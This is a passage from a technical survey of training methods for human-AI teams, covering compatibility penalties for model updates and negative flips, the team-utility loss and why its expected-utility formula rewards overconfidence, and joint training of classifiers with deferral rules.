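An old model trained on only 200 examples is weak, so a new model can disagree with it on many cases. The score of 0.40 is also hard to reconcile with a good classifier. If the old model was right about 70 of 100 patients, a new one that is right about only 40% of those 70 can be right about at most 58 of the 100. AUC depends only on ranking, so it can rise while the number of correct yes-or-no predictions falls. Part of the incompatibility may therefore come from the cut-off used for each classifier to predict death.

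Bansal and colleagues then retrained the logistic regression models with the penalty. As they raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but beyond about the middle of the curve, further gains required larger losses. New-error dissonance gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. The two imitation losses did worse because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated. These experiments involved no people, and the CAJA study used hand-written error boundaries, so neither measured how a team performs with a model trained with the penalty.

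### Personalised penalties

The global penalty counts an error on a case the user never sees as much as an error on one they see every day. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to cases from a particular user's history. Their example is a doctor who specialises in facial moles and whose AI gets better overall but worse on faces. They compared the unpersonalised loss with eight ways of weighting the user's own cases, and used held-out data to pick the best for each user.

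Personalising the penalty improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average. In an experiment with ten students from an online tutoring system, one student's trade-off improved by more than 300%, while three students' trade-offs got slightly worse. The gains tended to be larger for students whose data differed more from everyone else's. For the student with the largest gain, a model trained only on their own answers did slightly better still, so a separate model may have suited them better than a personalised penalty. Martinez and colleagues shuffled each student's history so that later cases resembled earlier ones, a similarity that can't be guaranteed in real use.

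### Negative flips

New errors appear even when the developer makes no substantive changes. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple classifiers on the same credit data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Both classifiers were about 70.5% accurate, but the average compatibility score was 94.5%, and more than a fifth of the second model's errors were new.

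*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, which is 12% in the 100-case example above. When the researchers trained a large image classifier twice from different starting values, both copies were 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of images. Replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no gain in accuracy.

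They tested the new-error penalty with λ set to 1, as a "naive baseline" for their own methods. The test sets were ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. The old and new models had the same design and training data:

| Training method | ImageNet error | ImageNet flips | iNaturalist error | iNaturalist flips |
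|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss only | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| New-error penalty | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Ensembles of 16 models | 26.0% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The penalty helped a little on ImageNet and made both measures worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a λ large enough to protect the old model's correct answers without making the network memorise those training images. This is loss-metric mismatch again, since memorising an image lowers the training loss but doesn't prevent flips on new images.

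Focal distillation trains the new model to match the old model's raw output scores on every image, with six times the weight on images the old model got right. On ImageNet, it cut flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by almost two-thirds and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Strict imitation, which matches scores only where the old model was right, left flips at 5.3%. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, had the fewest flips because averaging removes much of the random variation between training runs. But they need 16 times as many parameters, which makes them impractical for most large systems.

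Imitation performed worst in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The quality of the old model probably explains why their results differ from Yan and colleagues'. Yan and colleagues' old model was as accurate as the new one, so copying it lost little accuracy. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the new model a larger network and more training data. Ordinary training reduced the error rate from about 35% to 23.8%, with 3.6% flips. Focal distillation reduced flips to 2.4%, but its error rate was 27.9%. The new-error penalty gave slightly lower figures than ordinary training on both measures, with 3.1% flips and a 23.3% error rate.

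Both methods help less when an update adds new categories. When Yan and colleagues doubled the categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation reduced flips only from 8.1% to between 7.1% and 7.4%. For such updates, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes preserving the old model's margins between its categories, although this can make the new model worse at recognising the added ones.

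### Updates of language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) start from the new adapter and train it further on the same task data. For each word or part of a word, the loss pulls the adapter towards the new model as it was before this further training if the adapter's current prediction is right, and towards the old model if it is wrong.

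Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice language test, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. A method designed to reduce these flips cut them to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The higher accuracy accounts for much of this reduction, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer that can be new, but flips also fell as a share of the new model's errors, from 38% to 30%.

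The method worked poorly when the old model was weak. Phi 1 answered 3.4% of school mathematics problems correctly, and its successor, Phi 1.5, answered 30.0%. Training for compatibility lowered the successor's accuracy to 27.0% and reduced flips by only 0.04 percentage points.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when a new version can't give the right answer, it should repeat the old wrong one, because users may have learned to work around it. By this argument, copying old mistakes is useful, at least when the new model would have been wrong anyway. However, they acknowledge that their method could also pass on the old model's biases, and they did not test whether it does.

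Recent updates still cause many flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of the judgements wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right, a compatibility score of 0.72. Switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 introduced errors in 6.7% of the judgements the older model had got right. Companies that pay to use a model online usually can't retrain it with a penalty, so they have to measure flips and work around them. For search systems, *RAGFlip* (2026) counts flips query by query when a separately trained search component replaces the existing one.

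One workaround is to keep the old model and send it the cases the new one is likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests ways to identify these cases in five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On programming and harder mathematics, also considering how much the two versions differed in the probabilities they gave to the same text often helped. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three results they highlight was a clear net gain (1.8 percentage points), because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had right.

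*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to teaching a model that handles images and text to decline questions it can't answer. The method limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose, a formulation the paper credits to Xie and colleagues (2021). A limit may be easier to set than λ because a developer can directly state how many lost answers are acceptable.

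### Have users learned the old errors?

The argument for the penalty depends on people knowing where the old model makes errors. If they don't, a new error does the team no more harm than an old one. In the 100-case example, a user who accepts every recommendation makes 20 mistakes with the old model and 15 with the new one, even though 12 of the 15 are new. Even experienced users, such as the StarCraft players described earlier, can lack this knowledge.

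In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people notice model updates. Their 252 participants looked for matches to American Civil War portraits, using face-recognition models released in 2017 and 2021. The older model returned an average of 378 candidates per search, and the newer one returned 20. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, but they still rated the newer model as more accurate.

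Each participant did only eight searches, so they had little chance to learn either model's errors. A doctor who has used a system for a year may know it much better. An update can also do harm when users don't notice it, as the readmission example illustrates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a separate study in which a simple notice about the update helped repair trust after failures.

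The assumption holds more reliably when people have written their expectations into software. Srivastava and colleagues describe a company that detects fraudulent receipts by checking scanned text against a list of fake names, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. In their simulation, an update raised the scanner's accuracy on individual characters from 64% to 77%. But the new training data contained mislabelled zeros, and accuracy on zeros fell from 89% to 10%. The estimated chance of misreading "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%.

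### Does the penalty protect an outdated model?

New-error dissonance checks the old model's answers against the labels in the new training data, so it doesn't preserve answers that have become wrong if those labels are up to date. It can still stop the new model from correcting old errors, as it did for the 30 patients who looked identical. A strong penalty is harder to justify for a version that will be used for years, because users relearn an error boundary once but the loss of accuracy lasts as long as the model is in use.

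Telling users what has changed could reduce the need for a penalty. Bansal and colleagues consider this a useful addition, but point out that frequent updates would mean retraining users repeatedly, and that the changes may be too many or too complicated to summarise.

An old model can be more reliable than the labels used to train its replacement. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on a small, clean dataset, then updated it with a larger one that mislabelled some cars as trucks and vice versa. The new-error penalty improved both compatibility and overall accuracy. However, accuracy on cars and trucks often remained below the overall figure, and it did not reach the level the new model achieved with clean labels. The researchers also caution that a low compatibility score may do no harm in practice, since test sets can contain cases that users rarely meet. They add that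 a developer may reasonably accept new errors in return for better accuracy when little is at stake.

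## The team-utility loss: rewarding accuracy where people rely on the AI

The update penalty protects what people have learned about a model over months of use. People who know little about a model can still use its stated confidence, accepting high-confidence recommendations and checking the rest. In *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) designed a training loss for such users. The loss depends on the model's accuracy only where the user will accept its advice rather than do the work alone.

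The paper appeared at a conference in 2021 under the title *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* Bansal and colleagues answered that question "No" in the first version, but changed the answer to "not necessarily" in the published abstract.

### Payoffs and the acceptance threshold

For each case, the user sees a recommendation with a confidence figure. They either accept it, or ignore it and solve the case themselves. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving a case also costs λ in time and effort, whatever the outcome. (In the update penalty, λ was the weight on a term of the loss. Here it is a cost.)

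| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user is right with the same probability a on every case they solve, takes the confidence figure at face value, and picks the option with the higher average payoff. If the model's confidence is q, the averages are

accepting: q − (1 − q)β = (1 + β)q − β

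solving: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The user accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which happens when q is at or above the threshold

c = a − λ / (1 + β)

Most of the results below use β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1. With these values, the user is always right when working alone, but the effort cancels half the value of a right decision. The threshold is 0.75, and solving a case has a net value of 0.5. The threshold would rise to 0.95 if the penalty for a mistake were 9 instead of 1, or fall to 0.55 if the user were right only 80% of the time.

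With these payoffs, a team can do better with a less accurate model. Suppose one hospital classifier is at least 75% confident about 60 of 100 patients and right about 58 of them. It is right about 28 of the other 40, so its accuracy is 86%. The doctor accepts the 60 confident recommendations, for a payoff of 58 − 2 = 56, and solves the other 40 cases, for a payoff of 20. The average is 0.76 per patient. A second classifier is confident about 70 patients and right about 68 of them, but right about only 15 of the other 30, so its accuracy is 83%. The team's payoff is 66 from the accepted recommendations and 15 from the 30 cases the doctor solves, an average of 0.81 per patient. The average is higher because the second classifier is confident about more patients, and its extra errors are all on patients whom the doctor examines anyway.

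### From payoff to loss

Training needs a payoff for each past case, where the right answer y is known. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues define the expected utility of a case as

(1 + β)p(y) − β, if the model's confidence is at least c

(1 + β)a − β − λ, otherwise

With the values above, expected utility is 2p(y) − 1 when the user accepts the model's answer and 0.5 when the user solves the case. For a yes-or-no question, the model is confidently right when p(y) is between 0.75 and 1, and expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1 across that range. When p(y) is between 0.25 and 0.75, the user solves the case and expected utility stays at 0.5. When p(y) falls to 0.25, the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. Expected utility then drops abruptly to −0.5 and continues down to −1 as p(y) falls to 0.

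The simplest way to turn this into a loss is to put a minus sign in front of it. In the 2020 version, Bansal and colleagues first shift the formula up so that it is never negative, then take the logarithm and negate that, as in log-loss. Working this through for the values above gives

−log p(y) − 0.69, for accepted cases

−0.41, for solved cases

The logarithmic version therefore equals ordinary log-loss, apart from a constant, for the cases a user would accept, and is flat for the rest.

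### What retraining achieved

Bansal and colleagues used two artificial datasets and four real ones. They built one artificial dataset, Scenario1, so that giving up accuracy on uncertain cases should help. The other, Moons, consists of points in two interlocking crescents. The real datasets cover 1,000 German credit applicants, 9,861 credit-risk cases from the scoring company Fico, 6,172 recidivism cases and 21,139 hospital cases from the MIMIC database. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a small neural network with two hidden layers on each dataset. No people took part, and the formulas above stood in for the user.

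The 2020 version gives the change in accuracy and utility when the team loss replaces log-loss, averaged over 150 runs:

| Dataset | Linear: accuracy | Linear: utility | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | −0.16 | +0.165 | −0.04 | +0.008 |
| Moons | −0.01 | +0.020 | 0.00 | +0.007 |
| German credit | −0.004 | +0.009 | −0.02 | +0.003 |
| MIMIC | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.00 | +0.003 |
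| Recidivism | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | +0.001 |
| Fico | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.01 | +0.018 |

The only large gain in team utility was on the dataset designed to produce one, where the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 70% and utility rose from 0.59 to about 0.75. On real data, the largest gain was 0.018, and that model also became more accurate, so it didn't sacrifice accuracy for team performance.

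Where utility rose, the model changed in one of two ways. On Scenario1 and the German data, it lost accuracy on low-confidence cases and made more confident predictions. On Moons, and for the neural network on Fico, it became more accurate above the threshold but made fewer predictions with very high confidence. Either change increases the value of the advice the user accepts.

Bansal and colleagues looked for properties of the data that might explain the small gains. The number of input features made no clear difference. They also balanced the German and MIMIC data, where positive cases were the minority, and concluded that balancing helped. But the gain rose in only two of the four comparisons (from 0.003 to 0.024 for the neural network on the German data, and from 0.001 to 0.002 for the linear model on MIMIC) and fell in the other two.

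They also varied β, the penalty for a mistake. At β = 7, the linear Fico model trained with log-loss left the team worse off than a person working alone. This couldn't happen with a well-calibrated model, because a rational user would accept its advice only where the expected utility was at least as high as that of solving the case alone. At β = 7, that requires the model to be about 94% confident, so it must have been right less often than that on some of the cases where its confidence was higher. Recalibrating the model might have fixed this without a new loss.

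Bansal and colleagues report less favourable results in the published version. They distinguish expected utility, calculated from the model's probabilities with the formula above, from empirical utility, the payoff from the decisions the user would actually make. Expected utility usually rose after retraining, while accuracy fell by 0 to 0.247. Empirical utility fell for both kinds of model on all four real datasets. On Fico and recidivism it ended at 0.5, the payoff of a person who solves every case alone.

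The utility figures in the 2020 table seem to be empirical, since the linear Fico model's utility before retraining is 0.58 there and 0.575 in the published version. If so, retraining left that model's empirical utility unchanged in the first set of experiments and reduced it to 0.5 in the second.

### Why training stalled

When Bansal and colleagues first trained a model with the team loss, the loss never went down. A model with random starting parameters makes low-confidence predictions, so every case fell in the flat section of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

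To fix this, they used a warm start, training the model with log-loss until it stopped improving and then switching to the team loss. Some cases were now above the threshold and gave the optimiser a gradient. But a case at 60% confidence still contributed nothing, even if a small adjustment could have made the model confidently right about it. In the 2020 experiments, the models whose utility did not rise made the same predictions as before.

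A warm start also does not stop the model from drifting into the flat section later, and gradient descent cannot then move it out. Bansal and colleagues used a common penalty on large parameters, which may make this worse. When the model is unsure about every case, the only remaining slope comes from that penalty, which pulls the parameters towards zero and makes the model even less sure.

Bansal and colleagues found that local minima were not the whole cause of the poor results. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting from which every small step makes the loss worse although a better setting exists elsewhere. To check for this, they ran an exhaustive search, which tries out parameter settings instead of following a slope. Such a search is feasible only for very small models, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for training. They also tried an auxiliary loss, an extra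 term added to help the optimiser, but it had little effect. Another optimiser, Adam, had not helped in the 2020 experiments.

Giving more weight to the cases a user will accept is difficult here because the weights depend on the confidence of the model being trained. It worked for the update penalty, where the old model determined the weights in advance. One could train a model, give more weight to the cases it is confident about and train again, but Bansal and colleagues found in their initial analysis that this tends to oscillate and may never settle.

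### Expected utility rewards overconfidence

Expected utility rose while empirical utility fell because of the formula for expected utility, not because of optimisation problems. Arithmetic that is not in the paper shows this.

Take a group of cases on which the model is right 80% of the time, with β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1. If the model honestly reports a confidence of 0.8, the user accepts. The decisions are right 80% of the time, so the real payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. Under the expected-utility formula, p(y) is 0.8 for the four-fifths of cases where the model is right and 0.2 for the rest. The average is

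2(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) − 1 = 2(0.64 + 0.04) − 1 = 0.36

If the same model gives every prediction a confidence of 1, p(y) is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the average becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.60. The user makes the same decisions and earns the same payoff, but the score is much higher.

The derivation wrongly sets the chance of a right decision equal to the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. That would be correct for a user who chose at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, answering "yes" eight times in ten when the model puts "yes" at 80%. Such a user would be right only 68% of the time. The user assumed in the paper always takes the more probable answer and is right 80% of the time.

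| How often the model is right | Expected utility, honest confidence | Expected utility, claimed certainty | Real payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Solving the task has a utility of 0.5, so accepting the model's advice is worthwhile whenever the model is right at least 75% of the time. But a calibrated model has to be right about 85% of the time before its expected utility exceeds 0.5. Between 75% and 85%, advice worth accepting therefore scores lower than no advice. Training can raise the score by exaggerating the model's confidence or by lowering it below 0.75, neither of which helps the user.

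Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than their honest probabilities. For accepted cases, expected utility is a rescaled version of the probability assigned to the right answer, which *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives as an example of a rule that is not proper. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, showed that the equivalent rule for continuous quantities such as temperature rewards forecasters for putting too much probability on likely outcomes and too little on unlikely ones. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, found that with this rule the best strategy for yes-or-no events is to report 0 or 1, whichever is closer to one's real belief.

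Bansal and colleagues say that their measure favours calibrated beliefs, but a loss that is simply minus the expected utility favours miscalibrated ones in accepted cases. The logarithmic version avoids this fault because it matches log-loss in those cases, and log-loss is proper. However, its flat section is in the wrong place. By the same kind of calculation, a calibrated model has to be right about 92% of the time before accepting gives a lower loss than solving, so the incentive to lower a useful model's confidence is even stronger.

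### The credit-risk result

For the linear model on Fico, retraining with the team loss lowered the team's empirical utility from 0.575 to 0.5. The original model, trained with log-loss, was right about 73% of cases. The retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the user solved them all alone.

Bansal and colleagues explain that the model learned to be always unsure because the accurate classifier's expected utility was lower than the payoff of a person working alone. They add that being always unsure still improves expected utility. But the accurate classifier's real payoff was 0.075 higher than that of a person working alone.

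Suppose the accurate model was confident about half of the cases and right on 82.5% of those, and its confidence was well calibrated. The accepted half then has an actual utility of 0.65 per case and the other half 0.5, for an average of 0.575. The expected-utility formula gives the accepted half only 0.42, for an overall average of 0.46. Making the model unsure about everything would raise the formula's score from 0.46 to 0.5 but lower the actual utility from 0.575 to 0.5.

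Full confidence on every case wouldn't have fixed the score, because 2 × 0.73 − 1 is also 0.46. The model needed full confidence on the cases it predicted well and confidence below 75% on the others. A linear classifier can't separate cases that sharply, because its confidence changes gradually from one case to the next.

The retrained Fico and recidivism models no longer became unsure about everything when Bansal and colleagues assumed a user who is right only 80% of the time. They suggest that an AI has more opportunity to help a less accurate person. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since solving the task now has an expected utility of only 0.1. A calibrated model's expected utility exceeds this once it is right about 66% of the time, although accepting its answer is actually better than solving from 55%.

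This is a serious loss-metric mismatch. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term with the example of an image classifier whose training loss and test error followed curves of different shapes. On Fico, the training objective and the team's payoff moved in opposite directions.

### Scores that would reward honest confidence

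Empirical utility is a proper score. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to construct such scores, which is to score a forecast by the result of the action that is best according to that forecast. Honesty is then an optimal strategy for the forecaster. The user in Bansal and colleagues' paper chooses actions this way. If the model reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, the user accepts its answer and gets an average utility of 0.4, less than the 0.5 from solving the task themselves. Reporting 99% when the true figure is 80% doesn't change the utility, because the user accepts either way. But empirical utility changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly.

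Bröcker and Smith describe a small correction that makes their linear score proper, which is to add a term for how concentrated the forecast is. For a yes-or-no question, the corrected score, where lower is better, is

sum of the squared probabilities − 2p(y)

On the cases where the model is right 80% of the time, reporting 80% confidence now scores 0.68 − 1.36 = −0.68, and claiming certainty scores 1 − 1.60 = −0.60. The lower score is better, so this would remove the reward for exaggeration. A developer would still have to make the score agree with the payoff at the acceptance threshold.

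A more natural correction is to drop the assumption that every user has the same threshold. Suppose that effort costs λ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, with β = 1 and a = 1 as before. A user accepts advice given at confidence q if their own λ is at least 2(1 − q), and solves the case otherwise. Averaging the real payoffs over all users gives

average payoff = 1 − 2(1 − p(y))²

This is smooth and proper, and its slope is nonzero everywhere except at p(y) = 1. It is also squared loss with the sign flipped and the scale changed. If users vary this much, a developer who trains with squared loss is already training for the team's average payoff. The case for a special team loss is therefore strongest when users share a threshold and the developer knows roughly where it is.

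### Users who don't fit the assumptions

Bansal and colleagues propose an extension for users who are not always rational. With a small probability ε, such a user ignores the AI's confidence and chooses with equal probability between accepting the recommendation and solving the task themselves. The user accepts a low-confidence recommendation with probability ε/2 and a high-confidence one with probability 1 − ε/2. Expected utility is then the average of the two formulas, weighted by these probabilities.

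This makes the best outcome slightly worse and the worst slightly better, because the user sometimes checks a confidently wrong recommendation. With ε at 0.1, the score for a completely confident answer falls from 1 to 0.975 if the answer is right and rises from −1 to −0.925 if it is wrong.

The extension also gives the flat section a slope, since an unsure recommendation now has some chance of affecting the decision. But when ε is 0.1, this slope is only one-nineteenth of the slope for confident cases, so a model with mostly unsure cases would learn slowly. The mixture also still uses the formula that undervalues honest confidence, so even a better-behaved optimiser would be optimising the wrong objective.

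The loss could also be extended to users with a richer mental model of the AI. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who often override Autopilot because of the road or the weather, regardless of the system's confidence. They suggest a loss that is constant wherever the user would take over and equal to log-loss everywhere else. They expect it to be harder to optimise because its flat regions would have more complicated shapes.

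If a doctor accepts the model's recommendations for all elderly patients and no one else, the set of accepted cases doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The loss is then log-loss averaged over elderly patients, which gradient descent can easily minimise. Optimisation is harder when users combine features such as age with the model's confidence, or when they revise their rule after the model changes.

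AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, for example when conditions change after training, and their confidence figures may not reflect it. Bansal and colleagues therefore end the published paper by warning that a policy of accepting whatever the model is sure about is potentially dangerous in real use. They say that people who oversee AI should be aware of how far they rely on it and take full responsibility for the outcome. The danger is greater if the team loss also teaches a model to exaggerate its confidence, because users are then less likely to notice a doubtful recommendation.

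### Later ways round the flat regions

No later work appears to have repeated these experiments with a better optimiser, but researchers in a neighbouring field, decision-focused learning, have worked on the same obstacle. There, a model predicts quantities such as demand or travel times, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose a delivery route or a production schedule. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that developers usually train the predictor for accuracy and plan afterwards, whereas decision-focused methods train it for the quality of the resulting decision. Small changes in a prediction usually don't change the chosen route, so the gradient is again zero almost everywhere.

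*Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) deals with this by adding randomness to the predictions during training. In Bansal and colleagues' problem, training might add noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points to the model's confidence. If the model is 60% confident in a correct recommendation, the noisy figure passes the 75% threshold and the user accepts in about 6.7% of draws. At 61% confidence, this happens in about 8.1% of draws. Even in the flat section, the average payoff therefore rises with confidence when the recommendation is right and falls when it is wrong.

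To estimate the slope, the method draws many noisy predictions, measures the utility each one leads to, and makes those with higher utility more probable. It needs only the utility values, not their slope, so a developer could use empirical utility directly and avoid the flawed formula. In the experiments, this training always produced better decisions than training for accuracy. The amount of noise matters, though. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a case at 60% confidence would almost never cross the threshold, so its slope would be close to zero, while a lot of noise would blur the threshold.

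*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) refines the warm start by replacing its abrupt switch between losses with a gradual one. Training begins in the direction halfway between the slopes of the prediction loss and the decision loss, then gradually turns towards the decision loss. The prediction loss steadies the model early on, when its outputs are still unreliable. But the method uses the geometric mean of the two slopes' sizes, which is zero if either slope is zero. On the team loss, training would therefore probably also stall whenever the model was unsure about every case in a batch, unless someone changed that step.

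Huang and colleagues' method keeps an ordinary loss and adjusts its shape during training. A small controller network periodically raises or lowers the loss parameters slightly, then receives a reward of +1 if the evaluation measure improved on held-out cases and −1 if it did not. The measure does not have to be differentiable, so it could be a team's empirical utility. Huang and colleagues tested the method on classifying and comparing images, and their loss parameters control how heavily the loss penalises confusing one category with another. A team version would need parameters that can shift effort between accepted and solved cases.

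It is also possible to do without gradients. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, replaced the classifier with a short list of if-then rules. When a rule applies to a case, the system recommends its answer, provided the person seems likely to accept it. When no rule applies, it offers no advice. They also dropped the assumption of a rational user and estimated the probability p that a particular person will accept advice that contradicts them. After removing a term that the choice of rules can't change, the loss for each case is

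p × (1 if the answer is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person)

The answer here is the system's advice, or the person's own judgement if the system gives none, and α is the penalty for making the person think about a contradiction. Suppose a rule contradicts the person on yes-or-no cases where the rule is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts such advice half the time. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + α if the system gives the advice and 0.5 × 0.8 if it withholds it, so the system should give the advice only if α is below 0.3.

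Wolczynski and colleagues search for good rules by simulated annealing. The algorithm makes a random change to the rules and keeps it if the loss falls. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that raises the loss, so that it can escape local minima. Flat regions don't stop it, because it compares whole rule sets instead of measuring slopes. On three real and two artificial datasets, the resulting rules gave better team results than other rule-based systems, even when the estimates of p were imperfect. The people in these tests were simulated, and the tests don't show whether the rules would beat an accurate neural network. Random search over a network's thousands of parameters would be far slower. *The Value of AI Advice* develops the approach further, with a system that decides for each person whether advice is worth giving.

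Amin and colleagues also object that a rational user is a strong assumption, and they question whether one model should serve both kinds of case. They train one model to be right where people feel unsure and another to agree with people where they feel sure, then choose which model's advice to show for each case. Neither model has to learn through an acceptance threshold, so each can have an ordinary smooth loss. In a test on images, team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard model and 6% higher than with a single model trained for the team. The test used accuracy and confidence data from real people, but a formula determined when they would follow the advice.

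## Training a classifier together with its rule for asking a person

So far, the AI has made a recommendation on every case and the person has decided whether to follow it. A system can instead decide some cases itself and hand the others to a person, which researchers call deferral. This makes the team's decision rule f much simpler. The final answer is the person's judgement h(x) when the system defers and the model's answer m(x) otherwise, so developers don't have to predict how people react to advice.

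The rule for asking a person is now part of the system, so training can adjust it along with the classifier. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained the two together in *Learning to Complement Humans*.

### The team objective

For each case, the system sees x and sets q(x) to 1 to ask the person or 0 to answer alone. Asking costs c, which stands for the person's time. (In the previous section, c was the acceptance threshold and q the model's confidence.) Write u for the value of an answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and m(x, h) for the system's answer after it has heard the person's. The aim is to maximise the average of

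q(x) × [ u(y, m(x, h)) − c ] + (1 − q(x)) × u(y, m(x))

Ordinary training improves only m(x), as if the system never asked a person. A common approach is to train the classifier this way, freeze it, and then fit the rule for asking. Wilder and colleagues call this the fixed approach and compare it with their joint approach.

Suppose a hospital has 60 younger patients and 40 elderly ones. A simple classifier can diagnose 95% of one group correctly but only 60% of the other. The doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of the younger patients and 60% of the elderly ones. The fixed approach produces a classifier that does well on younger patients, because there are more of them. Asking the doctor then gains nothing, because the doctor is no more accurate than the classifier in either group, and the team gets 81 patients right. The joint approach can train the classifier to do well on elderly patients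 and send the younger ones to the doctor, so the team gets 95 right. If each question subtracts c = 0.1 from the score, the 60 questions reduce it to 89. The classifier's own accuracy over all 100 patients falls from 81% to 74%.

### Why the first loss was unstable

To give gradient descent a slope, Wilder and colleagues let q take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The most direct way to do this gives the loss

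q × l( y, m(x, h) ) + (1 − q) × l( y, m(x) ) + c q

Training with this loss was often unstable. The researchers' explanation is that the predictions and q can change sharply between similar cases, so the signal that each part receives from the other keeps changing. They got better results by blending the two answers first and computing a single loss on the blend:

l( y, q × m(x, h) + (1 − q) × m(x) ) + c q

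They also found it better to adopt the person's answer whenever the system asks. This replaces m(x, h) with h, which gives the person's answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. With log-loss, this simplification would make the direct version unusable, because when the person is wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0 under h and the loss is infinite for any q above 0. In the blend, the right answer still receives (1 − q) times the model's probability.

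The blended loss allows the model to be less accurate on cases that the person will handle. Suppose the person is right and the model could raise its probability for the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. If q is 0.1, this reduces the log-loss by 1.57, from 1.66 to 0.09. If q is 0.9, the loss was already 0.09 and falls by only 0.08, so gradient descent tends to use little of the model's capacity on this case.

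When the person is wrong, the log-loss is −log(1 − q) − log p, where q is the probability of asking the person and p is the model's probability for the right answer. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces this loss by 2.20 whatever the value of q. Training therefore lowers q on cases the person gets wrong and keeps improving the model on them, even where the system currently asks. Wilder and colleagues say that the loss depends only weakly on the model when q is close to 1, but with log-loss this is true only where the person was right.

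### When to ask

After training, the system has to turn the fractional q into a decision. A simple rule would be to ask whenever q is above 0.5. Wilder and colleagues also use the model's confidence, and ask if

(1 − q) × the model's highest probability < q

When this holds, the person's answer always has the highest probability in the blend. For example, if q is 0.4 and the model is 60% confident, the left side is 0.36, so the system asks the person. At 90% confidence, the left side is 0.54, so the system answers alone. The cost c doesn't appear in the rule because it already influenced q during training.

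Their second method calculates the value of information, meaning how much the person's response should improve the decision. It uses three models. The first estimates the probability that each possible answer is right given the case, the second estimates the probability of each response from the person given the case, and the third estimates the probability that each answer is right given both the case and the response. The system asks the person when the expected value of the best decision after asking, minus c, is higher than the value of deciding now.

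Suppose the first model gives a 70% chance of cancer and the pathologist is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is cancer. Without asking, the system's best decision is right 70% of the time. Asking raises this to 90%, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.2. If the model instead gives a 95% chance of cancer, cancer is still more likely than not even if the pathologist says "no". The pathologist's response can't change the decision, so the system shouldn't ask.

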